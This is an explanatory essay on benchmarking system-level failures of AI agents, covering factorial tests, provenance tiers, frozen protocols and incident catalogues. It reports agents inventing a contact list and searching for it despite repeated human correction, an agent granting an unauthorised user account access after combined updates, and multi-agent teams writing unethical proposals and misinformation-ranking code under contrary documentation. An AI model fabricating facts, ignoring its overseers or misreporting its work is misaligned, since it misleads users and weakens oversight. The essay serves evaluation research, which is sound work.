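# Designing benchmarks for system-level AI failures: held-out tracks, provenance tiers and frozen protocols

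## What a system-level failure is and why it is hard to benchmark

A benchmark is a set of test tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Developers use benchmarks to compare AI systems and find faults. The familiar kind tests one language model, a program trained to produce text, by scoring its answers to questions. Many AI products now connect the model to other parts, so that it can keep notes between sessions, search the web, run programs or pass work to other models that can do the same. A system-level failure occurs when the whole system goes wrong even though each part passes its own tests. A benchmark for these failures needs cases where this happens and evidence that the cause is the combination of parts rather than one weak part.

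### Terms and an everyday example

A *component* is a part of an AI system that someone can test or change separately. Components include the language model, its prompt (the instructions it receives with a task), its stored memory, and each tool it can use, such as a web search or a payment form. An *agent* is a language model working in a loop. The model proposes a step, and software carries it out and returns the result, until the task ends. The software around the model is the *harness*, which controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. In an evaluation, "harness" also means the software that runs the test. The *system* is the set of components running together, and in a large system a whole agent can be a component.

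An *instance* is one test case, made up of a setting, a task and a label, which is the verdict that counts as correct. A *track* is a part of a benchmark with its own instances, access rules and score. A benchmark might have an open track for practice and a closed one for ranking.

A *system-level failure* occurs when components run together but not when each runs alone under the same conditions. For example, two colleagues might go on holiday and each switch on an automatic email reply. A tester who writes to either mailbox from a normal account gets one reply, so both programs pass. But if one program's reply reaches the other mailbox, the two programs keep answering each other until somebody steps in or a mailbox fills up. Neither program violates its specification. The usual remedy is to answer each sender only once, but a designer would think of this rule only after considering how two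 such programs interact.

### Accidents without a broken part

Safety engineers described this pattern well before anyone built agents from language models. Leveson (2016), in *Engineering a Safer World*, separates component failure accidents, in which something breaks, from component interaction accidents, in which every part meets its requirements but the design of the whole is at fault. Her example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced spurious signals as they unfolded during the descent. Engineers expected this noise, and the legs were working properly. The onboard software treated the signals as proof of touchdown, which is what its programmers had learned they meant, and shut off the descent engines too early, causing the spacecraft to crash.

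In *Engineering a Safer World*, a component fails when it does not perform its intended function, as defined by its requirements. If a tester had fed the leg signal to the lander's software on a workbench, the software would have switched the engines off and passed the test. "Passes alone" therefore always means "passes against some stated requirement". If the requirement changes, the same event can count as a component failure instead of a system failure.

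An older theory of system accidents, by the sociologist Charles Perrow, was narrower because it mainly concerned broken parts. Perrow blamed designs whose interactions are too complex to foresee and whose coupling is so tight that a disturbance in one part quickly reaches the others. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, point out that working parts can also interact unsafely. They reject Perrow's conclusion that accidents in such systems are inevitable, because designers can simplify and decouple the systems.

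Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply this tradition to AI. They argue that benchmark scores for fairness, robustness or alignment describe a model, which is only one component of a system. One of their cases shows why a component's good record in one system does not carry over to another. When Boeing added a subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner, it told regulators that the subsystem's performance in a military tanker was sufficient evidence. The MAX-8 version differed in ways that pilots were not told about, and fatal accidents followed. Kroll and colleagues define an "AI system" broadly enough to include procurement, incentives and company culture. No benchmark can test those, so even a good benchmark of the technical system leaves out causes that safety engineers consider central.

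Some of the tradition's methods do carry over. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends planting known faults, an old practice in the engineering of dependable computers, at the points where one agent hands work to another. It suggests choosing those points using a sketch of who controls what, informed by a hazard-analysis method called Systems Theoretic Process Analysis.

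### Safe agents, unsafe systems

The current statement of the problem for AI agents comes from a report that the Gradient Institute, a research body, prepared for the Australian government. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, write that individually safe agents "do not necessarily compose into a safe multi-agent system". Their advice is to test the assembled system in the configuration that an organisation will deploy, over many rounds of interaction, because these failures take time to develop and a question-and-answer test will usually miss them. (Their "instance" is a running copy of an agent and their "tiers" are levels of governance; neither word has that sense here.)

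In one of the examples from Reid and colleagues, an employee on a short contract asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney and a hotel near a conference. The chatbot sends a second agent an accurate summary that omits the departure airport and cabin class. The second agent fills the gaps with its defaults, which suit executives at head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Reid and colleagues propose using a form with named fields, so that an empty field halts the booking.

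It is debatable whether this is a system-level failure in the strict sense, because a tester who gave the booking agent the same incomplete request would see the same wrong ticket. If the agent is required to book what the request states and use defaults for the rest, it passes alone and the fault lies in the combination. If it is required to ask when information is missing, the agent itself is defective. Cases like this are common enough to matter. Reid and colleagues cite a finding by Cemri and colleagues that roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems was a coordination failure between agents.

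The report also describes a real episode that is harder to classify. In mid-2025, agents built on models from several companies were organising an event in the AI Village, a public experiment. One agent, running OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. Another created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that came across the file then treated it as proof that the list was real. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although humans repeatedly told them that it didn't exist. The invention was a component failure. The long search looks like a product of the group and its shared files, but nobody can tell how much they contributed without running each agent alone. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that many of the failures they discuss spread or amplify a single agent's error.

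Franco and Gershenson (2026) also make a mathematical version of the claim in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. They model an agent as a fixed language model that repeatedly requests programs for a general-purpose computer to run. A run is unsafe if the agent ever requests a program from some dangerous class. In their basic construction, the agent requests a harmless program *p* and, if *p* finishes, requests a dangerous program *q*, so it is unsafe exactly when *p* finishes. For a suitable *p*, no algorithm can predict this for every input, because doing so would solve the halting problem. Limits on memory and running time make the question answerable in principle, though still intractable. They add that agents that are provably safe alone can behave unsafely as a group.

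These worst-case results rule out a method that works for every agent, but they don't show how often ordinary combinations go wrong. Measuring that requires running systems and counting failures, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*. They found 43 cases in which two changes to an agent's components were each safe alone but produced a violation together.

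### Other meanings of "emergent"

Writers often call such failures emergent. Kroll and colleagues explain that in safety science, a property is emergent if its description is compact for the whole system but unwieldy in terms of the parts. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) distinguish risks that emerge in this sense when a single agent is coupled to its tools, memory and surroundings from those that emerge when several agents influence one another. Both are within the scope of a system-level benchmark. Their single-agent examples include sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, but a bare model can show this with no tools, so it would count as a system-level failure only where the memory or the tools cause it.

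AI researchers use "emergent" for two different things. "Emergent abilities" are skills that appear as developers train larger models, so that a small model fails at a type of problem and a bigger one of the same design succeeds. "Emergent misalignment" occurs when developers fine-tune a model on one narrow kind of harmful answer and it then behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Both are changes in the model itself, through size or training, and a tester can observe them by questioning that model alone. A system-level failure can occur without a change in any component, because a change in what runs beside it is enough.

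### Why these failures are hard to benchmark

*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) observes that many benchmarks still test one boundary at a time, such as the one between a user and a model, whereas real failures cross several. Benchmarks that cover several boundaries are hard to build because examples are scarce. Systems of deliberately connected agents were rare in the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted up to mid-2026, so there are few deployments to collect failures from. Zhang and colleagues had to set up 2,144 test panels to get their 43 cases.

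Failures of multi-agent systems in general are easier to find. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) assembles 536 confirmed failures from three such systems. But a single weak agent may have caused any of these, and it takes further tests to tell which are system-level. Many benchmark designers therefore create failures themselves. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of catching agent failures, plants known faults in real runs because labelled examples of the kind it needs are scarce. In *AgentTrace* (2026), a study of how to find the root cause of a failure, all 550 scenarios are synthetic, each with a planted bug. Planting faults makes examples easier to get, but a method that finds planted faults may not find natural ones.

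System-level failures are also hard to label. A person can label a photograph by looking at it, but the evidence for a system-level failure is spread across a *trace*, the record of an entire run with its messages, tool calls and results. Such failures are hard to locate by reading alone, according to *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026). A single failure can also fit several categories. In *Repair or Resample?*, human adjudicators attached 1,482 category labels to the 536 failures, an average of 2.77 each.

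Even when researchers plant a fault deliberately, the correct label can be uncertain. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (2026) treats the planting as background information and requires the diagnosis to be based on the run's own records. The same planted fault can leave the suspected violation supported, ruled out or unknown, depending on what those records contain. Some failures also have no single culprit. Reid and colleagues use the term "diffuse causation" for harm that arises from many individually reasonable actions, for which a precise label such as "agent B, step 7" would be wrong.

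System-level failures are also hard to benchmark because language models usually pick each word by a random draw, so the same system can fail on one run and succeed on the next. If a failure occurs independently in a share *p* of runs, the probability that *k* runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. For a failure that occurs in 5% of runs, a single run misses it 95 times in 100, and a tester needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Chance can also make a component's failure look like a system-level one. A component that fails alone in 5% of runs will nearly always pass a single solo test, so when the full system fails, the tester will blame the combination. Repeated runs cost money, and published results often omit them. On the original leaderboard of *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, each of 16 entries gets one attempt at each of 555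 tasks, and the benchmark's documentation rightly describes the outcome as a single-run snapshot.

Finally, there are far more configurations than anyone can run. Zhang and colleagues count the combinations that draw on at least two kinds of component. With *d* kinds and *n* versions of each, the number is

Σ<sub>*k*=2</sub><sup>*d*</sup> C(*d*, *k*) *n*<sup>*k*</sup>,

where C(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* kinds out of *d*. Three kinds with ten versions each give 3 × 100 + 1,000 = 1,300 combinations, and one new version of one component adds 120 more. Designers have to select, and they also select the number of runs, the grader and the definition of a violation. The danger lies in making those choices after seeing results. If each of twenty configurations has an independent 5% chance of showing a spurious effect, the chance that at least one of them does is about 64%, and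 a designer who reports only that one has reported noise.

### Held-out tracks, provenance tiers and frozen protocols

Three safeguards address these difficulties. The first, a *held-out track*, contains instances that the developers of the tested systems cannot see or tune on. It guards against mistaking familiarity with the test for real improvement.

A *provenance tier* is a label for how an instance arose: observed in real use, reconstructed from a record, injected into an otherwise real run, or fully synthetic. It keeps readers from mistaking success on planted faults for success on natural ones. The term is not standardised. *CatchBench* uses nearly the same idea when it tags each record in one of its collections with its source and its labelling process, while *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026) uses "provenance" for the document a test item comes from.

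A *frozen protocol* is a full specification of data, configuration, grading and analysis that the designers fix and date before they see the results it governs. This prevents them from later choosing the configuration or scoring rule that gives the most striking answer. For example, *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark of whether deployed agents keep a stable identity, includes one control that the designers devised only after they had inspected the frozen results. They therefore reported it as a later addition and kept it out of the frozen scores.

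Benchmarks differ in the safeguards they use. *CatchBench* records origins, *CRM-Agent-Bench* fixes its task set and run settings, and *Identity Is More Than Recall* publishes a chronology of what its designers had seen before each freeze. Weak protocols remain common in some areas. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) reports flaws relevant to the score in 0% to 67.0% of runs across the groups it audited, some of which were already under suspicion. No standard scheme appears to combine the three safeguards, and a benchmark can follow a strict frozen protocol but merge planted and natural failures into one score.

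## Testing whether a failure belongs to the system or to a component

To classify a failure as system-level, benchmark designers have to show that each component behaves properly on its own. They usually do this with a *factorial test*, in which they switch two changes on and off independently and run all four combinations. Zhang and colleagues used this test on agents that change their own harness as they gain experience, by saving new memories, rewriting their prompts or building new tools. Each update may pass a safety check when the agent makes it and still conflict with an earlier update.

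### The four-run test

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a bank account. The agent follows a rule to let anyone in an authorised group use the accounts it has on record. An update to the prompt adds Bob to the group, and a separate update to the memory adds an account called BoA. To test the two updates together, a designer gives the agent the same request in four configurations, each labelled with two digits. The first digit shows whether the prompt update is on, and the second shows whether the memory update is on.

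- 00: Bob has no authorisation, and the agent has no record of BoA.
- 10: Bob has authorisation, but there is no BoA for him to use.
- 01: The agent knows about BoA, but Bob has no authorisation.
- 11: Bob can use BoA.

The model, the request, the environment and the rest of the harness are the same in all four configurations. Zhang and colleagues call such a set a *panel*.

The designer then keeps only the panels in which 00, 10 and 01 are all safe, and 10 and 01 also complete the user's task. If 10 is already unsafe, a violation in 11 doesn't show that the combination is at fault. The task requirement excludes updates that make an agent safe by making it useless, which would be unacceptable.

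In an eligible panel, a failure counts as system-level when configuration 11, which has both updates active, produces a violation that the other three configurations do not, and the execution record shows that the behaviour requires both updates. Zhang and colleagues examined the tool calls, their arguments and the resulting changes in the environment rather than relying only on a grader's "unsafe" label. Designers who plant faults need the same four configurations, because a planted fault may break the system by itself.

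A pass in a solo run such as 01 means little if the agent never retrieved the new memory, because the update then had no chance to do harm. Zhang and colleagues therefore define when each component counts as active: a memory when the agent retrieves it, a prompt when it governs the current run, a skill (a stored procedure) when the agent can see or invoke it, and a tool when it is available and takes part in the run. The verdict on 11 also depends on a requirement for the whole system. Neither update forbids Bob to use BoA, so unless somebody decided beforehand that he shouldn't, the agent has simply applied its rule.

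### What the test found

Zhang and colleagues installed published methods for updating memory, prompts, skills and tools in a shared harness, with Qwen3-32B as the language model. They wrote no malicious updates. The tasks came from three existing safety benchmarks in which agents use tools in simulated environments.

| Benchmark | Panels | Eligible panels | Failures only in 11 | Share of eligible panels | Share of all panels |
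|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 600 | 157 | 22 | 14.0% | 3.7% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 182 | 11 | 2 | 18.2% | 1.1% |
| Agent Security Bench | 1,362 | 1,243 | 19 | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The compositional failure rate that Zhang and colleagues report is a share of eligible panels. The last column, calculated from their counts, gives the share of all panels. Agent-SafetyBench has the highest rate among eligible panels and the lowest among all panels. AgentDojo's rate is nine times that of Agent Security Bench on one measure and less than three times on the other.

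The eligibility filter causes this. It let through 91% of the panels on Agent Security Bench, 26% on AgentDojo and 6% on Agent-SafetyBench. The rates differ partly because Zhang and colleagues had already screened the Agent Security Bench updates on the tasks that produced them. That screen rejected 61 of 235 update packages before any panels were counted, and they describe no such step for AgentDojo. They also removed four tasks whose wording might have authorised the dangerous action. This earlier screening left fewer panels for the eligibility filter to reject, so the denominators for Agent Security Bench and AgentDojo are not comparable.

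Eligible panels are the right denominator for measuring how often two changes fail together when each passes alone. But the result applies only to changes that survived that filter. Zhang and colleagues publish no breakdown of why panels dropped out, so readers cannot tell whether most of the AgentDojo updates were dangerous or merely unhelpful.

The panels are also less varied on AgentDojo than on Agent Security Bench, which spreads its panels over 47 tasks and ten agents in fields from law to aerospace. All 600 AgentDojo panels come from its banking environment and use 60 variants of one task, in which a user asks for a refund calculation. They combine a single tool update with one memory update and nine prompt updates. Every panel therefore contains the same new tool, and the 14% largely reflects that tool. An ordinary confidence interval would be much too narrow because it would treat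 the 157 eligible panels as independent. Agent-SafetyBench has too few panels to support a firm conclusion. With 2 failures in 11 panels, a 95% interval would run from about 2% to 52% even if the panels were independent.

Zhang and colleagues warn against reading the low rate on Agent Security Bench as weaker evidence, and say they did not set out to estimate how common these failures are in deployed systems. Their numbers support the claim that such failures exist. That claim is stronger because they fixed the set of panels before looking at any result from 11, so they could not keep only the panels that happened to fail.

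### Failures that need three changes

Some combinations of three components are unsafe even though every pair of them is safe. Suppose the bank example also needed a new payment tool before Bob could move any money. A designer who tested the prompt with the memory, the prompt with the tool, and the memory with the tool would find nothing wrong.

Testing three changes takes eight configurations: the baseline, three single changes, three pairs and the full set. Zhang and colleagues counted a three-way failure only if all seven smaller configurations were acceptable, which excludes any failure that a pair already causes. They found 15 among 138 eligible triples on AgentDojo (10.9%) and 3 among 578 on Agent Security Bench (0.5%). They left out Agent-SafetyBench because only 9 of its 637 candidate triples were eligible.

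These rates have the same weaknesses as the pairwise ones, and the filter is stricter because more configurations have to pass. Still, on AgentDojo, adding the last change broke about one in nine combinations that had passed every smaller test, which is evidence against testing only pairs.

### Chance failures and repeated runs

Chance alone can produce an apparent compositional failure. Suppose that every configuration fails 5% of the time, the two changes do not affect each other, and a designer runs each configuration once. The first three all pass with probability 0.95<sup>3</sup>, or about 86%, which makes the panel eligible. The run of 11 is independent of the others, so it fails in 5% of eligible panels. The benchmark then reports a compositional failure rate of 5% for a system with no interaction.

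Repeating the joint configuration helps. If the designer runs 11 ten times and requires at least three failures, the probability of a false alarm is

1 − Σ<sub>*i*=0</sub><sup>2</sup> C(10, *i*) 0.05<sup>*i*</sup> 0.95<sup>10−*i*</sup>,

which is about 1.2%. That is a large improvement, but 1,243 eligible panels would still produce some 14 false alarms. The rule also misses real failures. If a genuine interaction makes the system fail in 30% of runs, three or more failures turn up in ten runs only 62% of the time. Designers have to choose this threshold before they see the runs.

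Repeating 11 alone is not enough, because an unreliable component can pass its single solo run. Even ten clean solo runs rule out only failure rates above about 26%, at 95% confidence. But requiring ten clean runs from each of 00, 10 and 01 discards nearly 80% of panels when the background failure rate is 5%.

A better approach is to estimate a failure rate for each configuration and compare 11 with what the two changes would produce independently. If *f*<sub>00</sub>, *f*<sub>10</sub> and *f*<sub>01</sub> are the rates in the smaller configurations, the expected joint rate without an interaction is

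1 − (1 − *f*<sub>10</sub>)(1 − *f*<sub>01</sub>) / (1 − *f*<sub>00</sub>).

If a baseline system never fails and two changes each independently cause failure 10% of the time, the system with both changes will fail 19% of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). A joint rate of 19% is therefore no evidence of an interaction, even though it is nearly double the rate for either change alone.

Zhang and colleagues don't report the number of runs per configuration, even in the appendices that describe their protocol. They also don't report a random seed or a temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. If they ran each configuration once, a background failure rate of 1.5% would be enough to produce the rate on Agent Security Bench. The 14% on AgentDojo is harder to attribute to chance. Their inspection of the execution records should also remove failures that didn't involve both updates,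 although it is easy to find a plausible explanation involving both after a run has failed. The failure counts for 00, 10 and 01 would let readers estimate the background rate.

The worry is realistic for this model. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks. With Qwen3-32B in one of two harnesses, the share of tasks solved ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% between identical runs, even at temperature 0, where the output is supposed to be deterministic. Rounding errors and the way servers batch requests can still change a word. On one task, two runs matched for 93 tokens (word fragments) before one "searched" and the other "checked", and only the second run fixed the bug.

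Averages over 500 tasks don't show how much results vary between runs of a single task, and a panel is a single task. For a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that five attempts solve 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time. On the other tasks solved at least once, about 37% of the total, the verdict depends on which run the tester sees. These are failures to fix code, and safety violations may be more or less stable.

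The number of runs needed depends on the size of the difference. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), which compares coding agents on one task, reports that detecting a particular model upgrade takes about 21 runs of each version, and telling apart two agents that use the same model takes roughly 39 to 113. The ranking of the agents also reversed when the model changed, so a system-level failure is always a failure with a particular model. Zhang and colleagues kept their model fixed, and a different model might have kept Bob out of the account or let him in sooner.

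### The cost of testing every combination

Repeated runs multiply a number that is already large. The formula from the previous section for combinations of at least two kinds of component has a simpler form. If each of *d* components can stay as it was or take one of *n* new states, there are (1 + *n*)<sup>*d*</sup> configurations. Taking away the baseline and the *dn* single changes leaves

(1 + *n*)<sup>*d*</sup> − 1 − *dn*.

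In the earlier example of three components with ten states each, a fourth component of the same size would raise the total from 1,300 to 14,600. With three components, running all 1,331 configurations ten times each takes 13,310 runs for a single user request. Covering 60 requests, as on AgentDojo, would take almost 800,000 runs.

Designers need fewer runs if they share them across panels. The 600 AgentDojo panels contain 2,400 configurations, but only 1,320 are different, because many panels have the same baseline or the same single change. But if the new tool passes its one solo run by luck, ten panels can be admitted because of that run, and all ten may then show the same false interaction.

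A full factorial experiment is practical when the designer keeps the number of options small. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) varied five features of an agent: the information it received, whether it reasoned in writing, how firmly the prompt told it to check its work, its time limit and the size of its model. Each of the 432 resulting configurations ran five times on each of four scientific tasks, for 8,640 runs in all. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variation in scores on three of the tasks came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration.

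The features also interacted. A longer time limit increased the share of runs that finished with all three models, but the average score of finished runs rose with the largest model and fell with the two smaller ones. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that extra time mainly let the weaker agents carry on with a bad approach until they had something to submit. A designer who tested the time limit with only one model would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others. The study measured performance and left out memory and multiple agents, so it shows that the method is feasible but provides little evidence about safety.

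When a full experiment would take too many runs, software testers use a *covering array*, a short list of configurations in which every combination of values for any two components appears at least once. An example in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) has two settings with three values each and two with two values each, and needs nine tests instead of the 36 in the full list before exclusions.

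For three components with eleven options each (the original and ten new states), 121 configurations are enough to include every pair of options from different components once. The tester can arrange them in a square grid with a row for each prompt and a column for each memory, then assign one of the eleven tools to each cell so that each tool appears once in every row and column.

The method assumes that most failures involve only a few factors, an assumption that *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing image-recognition and similar systems, states explicitly. The three-way failures on AgentDojo are a reason for caution, since the grid contains only about 90 of the 1,000 possible triples. The cause of a failure in any one cell is also unclear, because the cell usually changes all three components at once. The tester still has to run the smaller configurations to find out whether the failure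 depends on all three, two or just one. Covering arrays can find candidates for the factorial test with relatively few runs, but they can't replace it.

Another screen takes even less compute because it requires no runs. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026) examines 1,520 add-on skills for agents. A scanner passed 651 of them as individually safe, which gives 211,575 pairs. The method combines the capabilities of each pair and looks for forbidden patterns, such as one skill that can read files alongside another that can send data over the internet. A match shows that a leak is possible, but finding out whether an agent would cause one requires running it. The scanner is also crude, since it reacts even to capabilities that a skill's description merely mentions. The screen would probably miss the Bob case, because adding a name to a list gives the agent no new capability.

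### Teams of agents compared with single agents

The factorial test is easy to adapt to updates that a designer can switch on and off. It is harder to apply to a team of agents, where removing one member changes everyone else's work. The most detailed recent comparison, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), instead compares a single agent with a team built on the same model and given the same tasks. In these "AI organisations", agents have different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal.

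In ten of the twelve tasks, a consultancy has to write a business proposal, and each task is based on conduct that a US federal agency has penalised. In one, a bank wants 25% more profit from lending and mentions that its most profitable customers often come from low-income households and certain minority communities. In the other two tasks, a software team has to build a news recommender, where false stories attract more views, and a system that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treatment costs eight times as much as discharge. The researchers ran each consultancy task 15 times and each software task 50 times. Seven language models graded the ethics of the proposals from 1 to 7, using a rubric adapted from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models. The researchers did not need judges for the software tasks, because they could run the code and count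 the false articles or missed cases.

With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics in the consultancy tasks, while the organisations did better on business goals. Some of the gap came from refusals, which earn top marks for ethics and were more common among single agents, but it was still 2.27 points with refusals excluded. Human raters who did not know which system had written a proposal also scored single agents higher on ethics, at 0.72 against 0.38 for organisations on a scale from 0 to 1. Only one crowdworker rated each of the 74 proposals, so this check does not measure agreement between raters.

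This is good evidence of a difference between two whole systems, and it rests on many more repetitions than Zhang and colleagues report. It doesn't meet the factorial standard, though, because moving from one agent to an organisation simultaneously changes the number of agents, their prompts, the division of the task, the flow of messages and the choice of who writes the final text. Shen and colleagues tried to narrow the difference by asking the single consultant to simulate a discussion between the same roles and by giving the single programmer more iterations. But the single agent is still a separate system rather than one of the organisation's components running alone.

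In one of their news recommenders, one agent wrote documentation saying the system would limit misinformation, while another wrote ranking code that put likely misinformation at the top. False stories made up 88% of the recommendations, against 20% in the corresponding single-agent run. Shen and colleagues blame the division of work, since neither agent saw the mismatch. But the ranking code was wrong regardless of the documentation. Nobody tested whether the coding agent would have written the same code from the same instructions without other agents. If it would have, the fault was in that agent, and the organisation only failed to catch it.

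The study does contain a two-by-two comparison, between single agents and organisations on one side and Opus 4.1 and the newer Opus 4.5 on the other. Shen and colleagues fit the equation

score = β<sub>1</sub> · organisation + β<sub>2</sub> · newer model + β<sub>3</sub> · (organisation × newer model),

plus a term for each consultancy task. On ethics scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the penalty for being an organisation is β<sub>1</sub> with the old model and β<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>3</sub> with the new one. It shrank from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 in the sepsis task. In the news task it stayed at 0.142, because the newer model improved single agents and organisations equally.

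The interaction term β<sub>3</sub> therefore measures how much of the gap a better model closes. It doesn't test whether two harmless changes become harmful together, since the organisation was already worse with the older model. The gap also depends on the model family. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics in both arrangements, and organisations built on GPT-5-mini often failed because the agents could not format their emails correctly.

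Shen and colleagues base their explanations on transcripts. Agents with narrow assignments, such as financial projections, tended to ignore ethics, and colleagues stopped emailing agents that raised objections. A designer could switch narrow assignments and selective emailing on (1) or off (0) separately. In 00, every agent would see the client's whole request and every message would reach everyone. In 10, the agents would get narrow assignments but still receive all messages, and in 01 they would see the whole request but choose whom to email. The organisations in the study correspond roughly to 11. If narrow assignments alone (10) produced the unethical proposals, they would be a sufficient cause. If only 11 did, with enough runs of each configuration to rule out chance, the failure would belong to the combination.

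## Labelling instances by where they came from

The factorial test establishes that a combination of components causes a failure in one particular instance, but a failure can pass the test even if no deployed system would ever show it. Whether the instance resembles anything that happens in practice depends on how it arose, which a provenance tier records.

### The four tiers

The scheme below is a synthesis of practices in several incident collections and benchmarks rather than an established standard.

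| Tier | How the instance arose | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | The failure happened in ordinary use and left a record | That such failures exist, and how often they occur if the designer knows how many runs there were | A firm conclusion about the cause, since nobody can rerun the original with one thing changed |
| Reconstructed | Someone rebuilt a documented failure from its record | That the failure can happen under stated conditions, and whether the reported cause produces it | How often it happens in use |
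| Injected | Someone planted a known fault in an otherwise real run or system | Whether that fault produces the failure, and whether a method can find it | That the fault arises by itself |
| Fully synthetic | Someone wrote the setting, the task and the fault | Coverage of situations with few or no recorded cases | That the failure exists outside the benchmark |

One well-documented case is enough to show that a type of failure exists, but estimating its frequency also requires the number of runs in which it could have happened. A company that finds 12 failures in 1,000 runs drawn at random from its own logs can make that estimate, but someone who collects 12 failures from news reports can't, because they don't know the number of runs. Both collections belong in the observed tier, so the tier label should come with a note on how the designers selected their cases.

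Many instances mix real and artificial parts. A workable rule is to label each one by the most artificial part that the failure depends on. If researchers attack a commercial product to demonstrate a flaw, the product is real but they planted the attack, so the instance is injected. Incident catalogues often list such demonstrations beside accidents.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It groups 487 records of publicly reported events involving AI agents into four "disclosure classes", and a separate field records whether anyone suffered a real consequence.

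| Disclosure class | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

These classes describe how an event became public, while the tiers describe how a test case arose. Still, the table shows why a designer cannot put a whole catalogue in the observed tier. More than half of the records come from the last two classes, where almost nobody was harmed.

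An instance's origin is also distinct from its label process, and *CatchBench* tags each one separately. A synthetic failure can have an exact label because the designer wrote the fault, while an observed failure can have a weak one because a model inferred the cause from a news story. Labels tend to be less certain for more realistic instances, so a designer who keeps only reliably labelled instances will discard mostly observed ones.

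### From an incident to a record

Kumar and colleagues began with 602 candidate events from 17 types of source, including vulnerability advisories, company disclosures, academic papers and press reports. Merging 115 duplicates left the 487 records. To enter the registry, an event needs a source that the curators can retrieve and a verbatim quotation that establishes what happened. They quarantined 52 leads without such a source and left them out of every statistic.

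Each record has a permanent identifier and fields for the kind of system, the agent's autonomy, the trigger, who acted and what followed. If the source doesn't establish a fact, the curators mark it as unknown, so a safeguard that the source doesn't mention isn't recorded as absent.

In 390 of the 487 records, the sources give no information on how safeguards performed, and the field for tool access is unknown in all of them. A designer would need this information to decide whether a failure came from the combination of agent, tools and safeguards or from one of these alone. So even when a public record shows that a system failed, it may not show whether the failure was system-level.

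The quotation also has limits, because it proves only that a source made a claim, which may be wrong. One person assigned or settled the initial labels, and a second person, who could see those labels, checked them all. Kumar and colleagues rightly report no agreement statistic, since the second person did not label the instances independently.

They also warn against treating counts as rates. Undisclosed events are missing, and successful safeguards rarely make the news. A large attack campaign counts as one record, however many victims it had. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system acted, 24% involved real harm. Excluding the website that supplied the most records raises this share to 31%, and excluding the top ten websites raises it to 40%.

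A second catalogue shows how much the share of incidents without an attacker depends on selection. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) collected reports for ROGUE-AI, a project that rebuilds incidents as tests. Of the 72 eligible incidents in their catalogue that caused harm in real use, 62 (86%) had no attacker. The corresponding figure from the registry's records of generative agents is 34 of 81 (42%). The catalogues cover different periods and have different entry rules, and neither percentage estimates how often deployed agents fail without an attacker.

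### From a record to a test case

Wang and colleagues describe the whole process of turning public reports into runnable tests, so readers can see what drops out along the way.

| Step | What remained | What dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Six rounds of web searches | 253 incidents | Incidents that nobody reported or the searches missed |
| Check against the most detailed source | 244 incidents | 2 that conflicted with their sources and 7 that stayed unconfirmed |
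| Eligibility rules | 199 incidents | Those where the agent's own choice did not cause the harm, or where a rebuild would require training a model |
| Selection and rebuilding | 108 replications of 96 incidents | Most incidents in the commonest classes |

The second step removed nine incidents, and 76 of the remaining 244 needed a correction, usually to a number, a date or a model's name. A benchmark built directly from headlines would have included those errors.

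In the last step, Wang and colleagues sorted the 199 incidents into 38 classes by setting and root cause. The largest class had 27 incidents, and 14 classes had one each. They used a fixed rule to choose the one or two best-documented incidents from each class, and later added others. This covers different failures well, but the mix of replications no longer matches the mix of reports, which already differed from the mix of failures in use.

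Of the 199 eligible incidents reported, only 8 fell into the multi-agent setting, where several agents interact, though failures in other settings can also involve a combination of one agent, its tools and its surroundings.

Models from two companies labelled each incident independently. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>),

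where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed share of matching labels and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Agreement ranged from 0.65 on whether the agent's decision caused the harm to 0.88 on the type of attacker. A third model settled disagreements on 134 incidents. One of the researchers then read 30 incidents at random and agreed with the final attacker and root-cause labels in all of them.

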